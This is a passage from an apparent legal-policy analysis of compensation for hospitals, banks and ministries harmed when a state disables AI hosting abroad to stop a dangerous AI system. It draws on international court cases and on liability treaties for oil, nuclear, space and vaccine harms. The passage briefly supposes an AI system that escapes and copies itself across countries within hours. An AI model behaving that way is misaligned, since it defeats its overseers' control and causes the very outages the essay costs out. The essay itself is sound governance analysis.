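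The ministry would have a weak defence for not having a second copy elsewhere if it argued that nobody expects a foreign state to disable a data centre, because a copy would also have protected the files from fire, flood and ordinary equipment failure. Its defence would be stronger if its contract required the provider to keep a copy at another site and the provider did not. Even then, the acting state could argue that the ministry should have checked.

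After the outage begins, victims must take reasonable steps to limit their losses. They cannot recover losses they could reasonably have avoided, but they can recover the cost of trying to avoid them. Suppose the hospital could have rented replacement capacity from day six for €300,000 a day and thereby avoided all its other losses. Its claim would be worth €5 million for the first five days and €1.2 million for the last four, a total of €6.2 million rather than €9 million.

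The duty to limit losses mainly reduces compensation for the period when the user state's legal case is strongest. During the emergency, the acting state has its best defence and the hospital has had no time to find an alternative. By day five the acting state no longer has that defence, but the hospital also has much less excuse for still being offline. In the example, the duty cuts the hospital's claim for days five to nine from €5 million to €2.2 million.

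What counts as reasonable mitigation depends on the victim. A large bank can probably move to another provider faster than a small hospital can, and rules may limit where the hospital can store patient records. If the takedown disconnected thousands of customers at once, there might be no spare capacity to rent. The acting state would also have difficulty arguing that the hospital acted too slowly if it had told the hospital each morning that service would resume that day.

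### What cloud contracts and insurance pay

A customer's contract with its cloud provider rarely covers more than a small part of the loss. Providers commonly promise a minimum percentage of uptime and give the customer a credit against future bills if they miss it. If the hospital pays €100,000 a month and receives a full month's credit, it recovers about 1% of its €9 million loss. Many contracts make the credit the only remedy for an outage, or cap damages at the previous year's fees.

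The provider may not owe even the credit. Force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from performing because of events outside its control, often cover war and government orders. Some contracts list these events separately from cyberattacks or power failures, so whether the provider is excused could depend on how the acting state disabled the site. None of these terms protects the acting state, which is not a party to the contract.

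A tribunal should deduct a credit only if the credit compensates for a loss included in the claim. If the hospital claims the fees it paid for nine days without service, it must subtract the credit for those fees. If it claims only for extra staff and cancelled operations, the tribunal should not deduct the credit, because it covers a different loss.

Insurance could pay much more, but policies often exclude acts of war and failures of power or telecommunications networks. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from stand-alone cyber policies, including attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. It also told them to state whether each policy covers computers outside the affected state. Older wording can favour the customer. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that insurers could not use a traditional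 exclusion for hostile or warlike action to refuse the drug company Merck's claim over NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that several governments attributed to Russia.

To defeat a plea of necessity, the user state would argue that the outage seriously impaired one of its essential interests, but the bank's insurer could quote that argument as evidence that one of these exclusions applies and refuse to pay.

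If the insurer pays, the bank cannot collect the same money twice. Suppose the bank receives €10 million for its €45 million loss. It still bears €35 million, and under many national laws the insurer takes over the claim for the other €10 million. If the insurer is foreign, the acting state could object that no national of the user state bears that amount. The bank should therefore tell its government about any insurance payment before the government presents the claim.

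### When the evidence is weak

*Armed Activities* shows how much a claimant can lose through poor evidence. In 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible for its army's unlawful fighting in the DRC between 1998 and 2003, and left the two governments to agree on compensation. They failed to agree, and the DRC claimed more than $11.3 billion. In 2022 the Court awarded it $325 million, about 3% of the claim. *International Law Matters*, published by the Indian defence research institute IDSA, breaks the award down into $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for the environment and natural resources.

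The DRC attributed 180,000 civilian deaths to Uganda, using a calculation that was easy to attack. It took an estimate of 3.9 million deaths above the normal rate, rounded it up to four million, divided it by ten for caution and multiplied the result by 0.45 as Uganda's share. Forms its own commission had collected recorded 5,440 deaths. The International Court of Justice found that the 45% share, which was supposed to reflect how much territory Uganda influenced, had no basis in law or fact.

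A user state could easily make the same mistake by multiplying the number of hospitals in the country by an average daily cost and attributing a round percentage of the total to the takedown. It should also not add a general fall in national output, since the DRC claimed $5.7 billion for macroeconomic damage and received nothing.

However, the Court did not require proof of every individual injury. It accepted that in exceptional cases it may award a global sum, a single figure for a whole category of harm. The evidence must leave no doubt that the wrongful act caused a substantiated injury, even if it does not allow a precise valuation. The sum must fall within the range that the evidence indicates, and the Court may take fairness into account. In principle, the Court also applied a lower standard of proof to the amount of damage than to responsibility. In an opinion published by the International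 Court of Justice (2022), a judge who voted for the $225 million objected that the Court had failed to apply that lower standard.

A global sum would suit a takedown that cut off thousands of small customers, since the user state could not document each customer's loss. A tribunal would probably expect more evidence for a single hospital or bank. The Court was flexible because some 20 years had passed and much of the evidence no longer existed or was out of reach. Data centre customers, however, normally have logs, invoices and accounts. The ministry has the best case for leniency, because the takedown may have destroyed the records showing what its files were worth.

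The acting state will hold some of the best evidence, such as records of exactly when it cut and restored each connection. The Court can expect more from a party that is better placed to establish a fact, but it will not presume that missing documents would have supported the claimant. It prefers accounts written at the time by people with direct knowledge, and treats material prepared for the case with caution. A ward's daily list of cancelled operations could therefore carry more weight than a consultant's report written two years later.

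### When the takedown was only partly justified

The acting state might have needed to stop the AI system but also wanted to search the servers or hurt a commercial rival. An investment dispute over Indian satellites shows one way to calculate compensation when a measure has mixed purposes.

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space programme, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian company. In February 2011 the Indian government cancelled the deal and reserved the radio spectrum for the armed forces, railways and other public uses. Three Mauritian shareholders of Devas claimed compensation under the investment treaty between India and Mauritius, which contained an exception for measures directed to protecting essential security interests.

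In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016), a majority of the arbitrators held that this exception covered military needs but not railways or general social needs. They attributed 60% of the spectrum to security and ruled that India owed compensation for the other 40%. This split was a judgement, since India had shown that its armed forces had asked for a great deal of spectrum but not that it had allocated any specific amount to them.

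In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Quantum* (2020), the arbitrators valued Devas at $740 million and based the damages on that 40%, or $296 million. They awarded each of the three shareholders a part of this sum in proportion to its stake. Two held 17.06% each and received about $50.5 million apiece, while the third held 3.48% and received about $10.3 million.

If a tribunal applied the same percentages to the first four days of the takedown, the acting state would owe 40% of the €24 million lost, or €9.6 million. Adding the €30 million for days five to nine gives €39.6 million, excluding any compensation for the ministry's files. This assumes that every loss involved a breach of the user state's rights and that the tribunal would award nothing for the justified 60%.

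This method is hard to apply to a shutdown of AI hosting. Spectrum is divisible, so the arbitrators could imagine India keeping part of it for the army and leaving the rest to Devas. An acting state that cuts the power to a whole building takes a single step, and the hospital loses the same service whatever share of the motive was legitimate. Dividing the losses by place or time is more convincing where the facts allow it. If the AI system ran in one hall and the acting state could have left the hospital's hall running, necessity would not cover the hospital's loss on any of the nine days.

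The other problem is that the arbitrators were applying a treaty exception. Necessity has stricter conditions, and an otherwise necessary shutdown does not become only 60% necessary just because the state had mixed motives. If a user state cites the case, the acting state could also use it to argue that it owes nothing for the justified part, because the Permanent Court of Arbitration award holds that a state that properly relies on the treaty's security exception owes no compensation for measures the exception covers.

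The bank could find more help in how the arbitrators valued Devas. They forecast the company's future income and discounted it to its present value, although Devas had not yet launched its commercial service. Among other changes to the claimants' figures, they raised the discount rate from 10.43% to about 11% and cut the long-term growth rate from 4.5% to 3.5%. A bank with years of steady earnings needs much less forecasting to show what it lost in nine days.

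India also had to pay interest from the day of the cancellation until it paid the compensation, at two percentage points above a standard bank lending rate. Article 38 of the ILC Articles allows interest where full reparation requires it. Simple interest at 4% on the hospital's and the ministry's €21 million would add €4.2 million over five years. The bank could not claim lost profit and interest on the same capital for the same period, because it could not have used the money to earn both.

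## Agreeing on compensation before an emergency

In the worked example, the acting state might owe nothing, €66 million or one of several sums in between, because the main rules are unsettled. States could settle them by treaty before a takedown, as they have already done for oil spills, falling satellites and nuclear accidents. The results for the hospital, the bank and the ministry would differ depending on which of those treaties states used as a model.

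### Paying for mistakes and excess

The closest model is the 1969 *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, an oil spill treaty that followed the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. Before acting against a ship, the coastal state must consult other affected states and notify the people and companies it knows are likely to be affected, unless extreme urgency leaves no time. Its measures must be proportionate, stop once they have worked, and not interfere unnecessarily with the interests of third states or private parties.

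Under Article VI, the acting state pays only for damage from excessive measures. In the example, it would owe the €30 million lost on days five to nine, or €42 million if wiping the ministry's files was also unnecessary. The victims would not be compensated for their losses in the first four days.

Article VI still helps bystanders, because it covers damage to "others" and does not require them to prove a breach of their own rights. The bank could therefore recover the €25 million it lost after the danger had passed, although its claim under general law is weak. If negotiations fail, either side can demand conciliation and then arbitration. The acting state cannot refuse either one merely because the victims have not first sued in its courts.

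The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has two similar compensation rules that treat honest mistakes differently. A warship's crew may board a foreign ship on the high seas if they reasonably suspect, for example, piracy or slave trading. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, Article 110(3) requires compensation, even if the suspicion was reasonable. Article 232, which covers the enforcement of pollution rules, makes a state liable for measures that were unlawful or went beyond what was reasonably required given the information available. It also requires the state to let victims sue in its courts.

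If convincing but false intelligence led the acting state to disable the wrong data centre, a rule like Article 110(3) would make it pay, while a rule like Article 232 might not. A takedown treaty could apply the stricter rule to the choice of target, because the acting state chose to trust its intelligence and the hospital had no chance to check it. The treaty could apply the more lenient rule to the method and duration, because officials who have found the right target still have to decide quickly how much of the site to switch off. Article 110(3) compensates only the boarded ship, so a takedown treaty would have to mention the data centre's customers expressly.

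### Cosmos 954 and liability without fault

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. According to the International Trade Centre's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, states had applied these rules only once by 2005, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over Canada.

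On 24 January 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. The Canadian armed forces and nuclear regulator searched for debris and cleaned it up until October, at a cost of almost C$14 million. According to the documents in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 and accepted C$3 million, just under half its claim and about a fifth of its costs.

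Canada chose to claim less than its costs. As *After the Fall* explains, it asked only for expenses it would not otherwise have had, such as extra equipment, and left out interest. The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980, and their agreement did not expressly acknowledge Soviet liability. Because liability was absolute, Canada did not have to argue that the Soviet Union had been careless, but it still had to negotiate the sum and waited more than three years for it.

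Canada also had to show that its loss counted as damage under the convention, which covers death, injury and damage to property. It argued that radioactive debris damaged property by making land unfit for use. A hospital whose computers still worked but couldn't access its records would need a similar argument, and the bank's lost profit would be even harder to count as damage. A takedown treaty should therefore list loss of service as a kind of damage.

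A launching state resembles the origin state more than the acting state, because it created the danger. If origin states accepted the same liability as launching states, a user state would no longer have to prove a failure of due diligence, but it would still have to identify the origin state. The Soviet Union admitted that it owned the satellite, and one fragment carried Cyrillic letters. An AI system that has copied itself across several countries may leave no such evidence.

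### Nuclear accidents and oil spills

Nuclear treaties make a plant's operator liable without fault and generally protect everyone else, including suppliers, from claims, which lawyers call channelling. Victims know whom to sue, and insurers can concentrate their cover on one company. The treaties also limit the operator's liability and add public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the three layers of the European system as at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the participating states together.

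The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar structure for nuclear accidents in the United States. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is the third layer. The government's layer is less certain than the others because the act commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't set an amount.

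Channelling liability to the company that ran the AI system would make claiming simple for the hospital. But the Paris Convention, the main European nuclear liability treaty, exempts the operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict or hostilities (Article 9). If a takedown treaty copied that exemption and the acting state bombed the data centre, the operator might owe nothing. Drafters would have to exclude takedowns from the exemption or provide another source of compensation.

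Oil pollution treaties contain a better rule. The 1969 convention on civil liability for oil pollution, which came out of the same conference as the intervention convention, makes the shipowner liable even without fault, subject to limits and exceptions. Its definition of pollution damage includes damage caused by reasonable measures to prevent pollution, even if someone else took them. If states applied the same definition to AI, whoever was liable for the dangerous system would pay for the harm from a reasonable takedown, which came to €24 million in the first four days of the example. The acting state would pay for any harm it caused by going further than was reasonable.

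A shipowner may be unable to pay for a large oil spill, so states agreed in 1971 to create an additional compensation fund. The preamble to the *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* says that the owners of oil cargoes should share the cost with the shipping industry. A 1992 convention has replaced the 1971 one, but companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea still finance the system. The equivalent for AI would be a levy on the companies that profit from running powerful models as well as those that own the data centres.

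### Vaccine injuries

COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, compensated people for serious vaccine injuries regardless of who was at fault. It covered 92 economies and financed the payments through a small levy on each dose, according to WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*. Donors provided the money, and the scheme had additional insurance, according to Gavi's *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme*. The insurance provided up to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *150 million made available for covid 19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*.

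TechNet-21's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program for AMC Eligible Economies* describes a single payment for death or permanent impairment, in full and final settlement of the claim. Claimants did not need a lawsuit or a government willing to take up their case, so a similar program would suit the patient's family well. Lump sums are also practical for deaths because they avoid long arguments about each victim's income. The program would do less for the other victims. A lump sum would suit the bank poorly, for example, because two banks can lose very different amounts in the same outage.

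The table shows roughly what each model would mean if states adapted it to the worked example.

| Model | Who pays | When | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil intervention, Article VI | Acting state | Measures exceeded what was necessary | €30 million, or €42 million if wiping the files was unnecessary |
| Boarding of ships, Article 110(3) | Acting state | The suspicion was unfounded | Nothing, because the AI system was there and was dangerous |
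| Pollution enforcement, Article 232 | Acting state | Measures were unlawful or excessive on the information available | As under Article VI, unless the acting state reasonably believed on day five that the danger continued |
| Space objects | Origin state | No fault required | The death and perhaps the ministry's €12 million, but probably not the other losses |
| Nuclear accidents | Operator, then public funds | No fault required | The losses the treaty lists, up to its limit |
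| COVAX | A fund | No fault required | A lump sum for the patient's family |

### What the AI proposals cover

Published proposals for AI include little of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, contains a full draft treaty that would ban the development of AI far more capable than humans. Article XII lets a party sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort if there is credible evidence that somebody is breaking the ban, even in a country that has not joined the treaty.

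The draft addresses bystanders in one sentence, which requires parties to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each action. If it finds an action unnecessary or disproportionate, its listed responses include extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and sanctions, but not compensation for bystanders such as a hospital. The council decides by consensus, so either country could probably block a finding against itself.

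A user state that joined this treaty might be worse off than under present law. It would have agreed in advance to necessary and proportionate takedowns, so the acting state could argue that a takedown breached no obligation to the user state. The user state would also have promised not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. A user state outside the treaty would keep its existing rights, because a treaty does not bind states that have not accepted it. States invited to join should therefore ask for a compensation clause before they sign.

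The draft could also reduce the harm by having parties try to keep AI chips and unrelated computers in separate facilities. This is mainly meant to make inspections easier, but it would also make it easier to disable the AI system without disconnecting a hospital. Scher and colleagues concede that operators often house the two together now and that separating them may not be worth the inconvenience. They also expect that a state could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, but the Yandex outages of October 2026 suggest otherwise for sites that also run ordinary services.

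The insurance proposals of 2025 and 2026 address the harm that AI systems themselves cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends layers of private insurance, with the government paying for losses that exceed them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests an insurer owned by AI developers, which governments could include in their emergency plans. States could use either structure for takedowns, but the policies would have to cover harm from a government's response as well as from the AI system.

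Tran considers cross-border liability and finds useful features in the nuclear, vaccine and environmental schemes, but deliberately proposes no institution. One obstacle is that rivalry between the United States and China makes a common system hard to negotiate, and another is that public money could protect private profits. Tran thinks a publicly funded scheme is easier to defend if the government is deeply involved in the activity that creates the risk. A state that shuts down AI hosting abroad meets that condition because it orders the shutdown itself.

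### Who should pay, and for what

Drafters could make the acting state, the origin state or the AI industry pay. The acting state controls the method and is the easiest to identify once it admits the takedown, but it may have protected everyone else as well. The origin state had the best chance to prevent the danger, but investigators may never identify it. The industry has money and benefits from AI hosting, but careful companies would pay for careless ones.

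Channelling all liability to one company would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. Tran points out that a nuclear operator is usually large, whereas a small firm may run an AI system built on someone else's model. Holding the original developer liable would give claimants a richer defendant, but it could be unfair if the small firm had removed the safeguards. A fund could pay the hospital first and work out each company's share afterwards.

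The drafters must then decide whether liability should depend on fault. A fault rule is fairer to a state that acted carefully, and it encourages states to take care. But the hospital would need to obtain intelligence files to prove fault, and the first four days might still go uncompensated. Liability without fault would cover those days, and most disputes would then be about the amount of compensation. The drafters could combine the two by compensating victims regardless of fault and using fault only to decide which state or company finally bears the cost.

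A limit on total compensation makes it easier to insure the risk and to persuade finance ministries to sign. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the American limit on nuclear liability should help victims get money quickly but leaves a gap if the damage exceeds it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that a limit lowers premiums but may create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

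A treaty that limits compensation also needs an order of priority. Suppose a fund can pay only €40 million towards the €66 million in the example. If every victim receives the same percentage, the hospital gets about €5.5 million of its €9 million. If the hospital is paid first, it gets the full €9 million and the other victims share €31 million, which leaves the bank with about €24.5 million and the ministry with €6.5 million. Putting hospitals first seems right, because patients suffer if a hospital runs out of money, while a bank's shareholders can usually wait.

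The speed of payment matters as much as priority. An interim payment of €1.2 million would let the hospital rent replacement capacity for the last four days and avoid €4 million in losses. The fund could make such payments within a day or two, without deciding who was liable, and deduct them from the final award. Unlike *ex gratia* payments, they would not depend on the acting state's goodwill. The main objection is that early payments attract false or inflated claims. Hospitals could reduce that risk by registering their critical services with the fund beforehand, though the fund would have to keep the list secret from attackers.

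### Proof, deadlines and forum

A no-fault scheme still needs a way to decide whether the takedown caused the loss. For short outages, the treaty could presume causation if connection records show that the hospital lost service when the acting state disabled the site. The acting state could then try to prove another cause. This presumption would make claims much easier for the hospital, which cannot inspect the disabled servers. Claims for a death or a large lost profit would still need closer examination.

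Scher and colleagues would require a state that takes protective action to publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. A compensation treaty could allow these statements as evidence. For example, a state that had promised to stop once the AI system was confined would struggle to explain why it kept the site offline for five more days.

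Early deadlines for claims let governments and insurers close their accounts, and most victims of an outage know their losses within months. The Space Liability Convention allows one year from the date of the damage or from when the responsible launching state is identified. A treaty on takedowns would need the second option for covert operations, because a hospital might not learn for years who disabled the site it relied on. Some injuries also appear late, such as when missing records delay a cancer diagnosis. The European nuclear system, as Tran describes it, generally allows ten years for property claims and, since its 2004 revision, 30 years for personal injury. A takedown treaty could allow two or three years for financial losses and much longer for injuries.

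The choice of forum affects how quickly claims are resolved and how much people trust the outcome. Arbitration like that in the 1969 intervention convention suits disputes between governments but is too expensive for thousands of small customers. The acting state's own courts, where claims would go under Article 232, have more staff but may be reluctant to examine a security operation. Nuclear treaties concentrate claims in one country's courts, which prevents contradictory judgments. After a takedown, that country would probably be the host state, whose government might be at fault.

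An administrative office like the one that ran the COVAX scheme would be faster, but it needs independent review. University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* reports that the scheme heard appeals against its own decisions and that claimants had to choose between using it and going to court. A takedown fund could let victims see its offer before they give up the right to sue, and send appeals to outside arbitrators. It should publish its results, because approval does not always lead to prompt payment. According to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*, a separate American no-fault scheme for vaccines and other emergency medical products had paid only 51 of the 92 claims it had found eligible, a total of nearly $6.5 million.

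Drafters also have to decide whether to protect victims in countries that have not joined the agreement. Until the late 1980s, two groups of states had separate nuclear liability treaties, and victims in one group were not automatically entitled to compensation for an accident in the other. A similar gap would be worse for AI hosting, because a hospital may not know which country its data is in. Covering every hospital would be fairer, but it would give governments less reason to join and contribute. One compromise is to compensate for deaths and make interim payments to hospitals in every country, but pay companies only in member states.

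### Delay and carelessness

A duty to pay could discourage a takedown even when its worldwide benefits exceed the losses it causes. Suppose a takedown would prevent €50 million of damage in the acting state and €200 million elsewhere, while causing €66 million of losses to third parties. The benefits exceed the losses by €184 million. But if the acting state must cover all the losses, it pays €66 million to save itself €50 million, so a government that considered only its own budget would leave the AI system running.

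Immunity creates the opposite problem. Suppose isolating the right servers would cost an extra €5 million but reduce losses abroad from €66 million to €10 million. An immune state has a financial reason to cut power to the whole building instead, which saves it €5 million but causes €56 million more harm. A state that had to pay for all the harm would choose to isolate the servers, because that would cost it €15 million rather than €66 million.

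The risk of delay is probably smallest when the acting state itself faces a catastrophe, because compensating a few hospitals is a minor cost by comparison. It is greater when most of the danger is to other countries or the evidence is uncertain. A short delay can be useful if officials spend it calling the data centre's operator, but if the AI system can copy itself within hours, waiting may make the takedown useless. Almost every takedown carries a risk of carelessness, including those that a government would carry out anyway. Diplomatic embarrassment reduces this risk somewhat, though less when the victims live in small countries with little influence.

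These considerations count against both complete immunity and making the acting state pay for all the harm. The intervention convention's rule seems a reasonable compromise on what the acting state itself should pay, because the state owes nothing for careful action but must compensate for harm caused by excessive measures. The rule's weakness is that innocent victims bear the losses from careful action.

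### How a shared fund changes the incentives

A fund can fill that gap. If the acting state contributes 10% of the fund's payments, the takedown that causes third parties €66 million in harm costs that state €6.6 million and saves it €50 million, so it has a good reason to act. User states might also be more willing to cooperate if they know that somebody will compensate their hospitals.

On its own, however, the fund again leaves the acting state with little financial reason to take care. Isolating the servers reduces third-party losses by €56 million, but a state that pays only 10% of those losses saves €5.6 million, barely more than the €5 million that isolation costs. If its share were 5%, cutting the power would be cheaper. The fund should therefore recover the full cost of unnecessary harm from the acting state. A state that cut the power when it could have isolated the servers would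 then pay at least €56 million, while a state that carried out a necessary takedown would pay only its normal contribution.

Officials might still delay, because they cannot know what arbitrators will later call unnecessary. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring arbitrators to judge officials on the information they had at the time, as Article 232 does, and by limiting what the fund can recover for decisions made in the first few hours.

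The compensation scheme should also encourage companies and customers to take care. A flat levy on AI hosting gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one, so a developer's contributions should rise after one of its AIs escapes, and the fund should be able to sue a developer that was negligent. The register of large chip clusters that Scher and colleagues propose could help calculate the levy. Customers also need a reason to keep backups, so the fund could pay less to a customer, such as a ministry, that kept the only copy of its data in one building.

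Suppose the fund in the worked example covers costs and lost data but not lost profit, to keep the levy affordable. It would pay €9 million to the hospital, €18 million to the bank and €12 million to the ministry, or €39 million in total, plus a lump sum to the patient's family. It would then recover €15 million from the acting state for days five to nine, and also the ministry's €12 million if wiping the files was unnecessary. The bank could claim its €15 million in lost profit for days five to nine directly from the acting state. It would bear the remaining €12 million of its lost profit itself unless the origin state or the developer was liable.

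States could begin without a worldwide treaty. COVAX operated under a published protocol, with money from a levy and donations. A few governments that use the same cloud regions could start with a smaller fund for hospitals and emergency services, then add banks and other companies once they had agreed on who should contribute.
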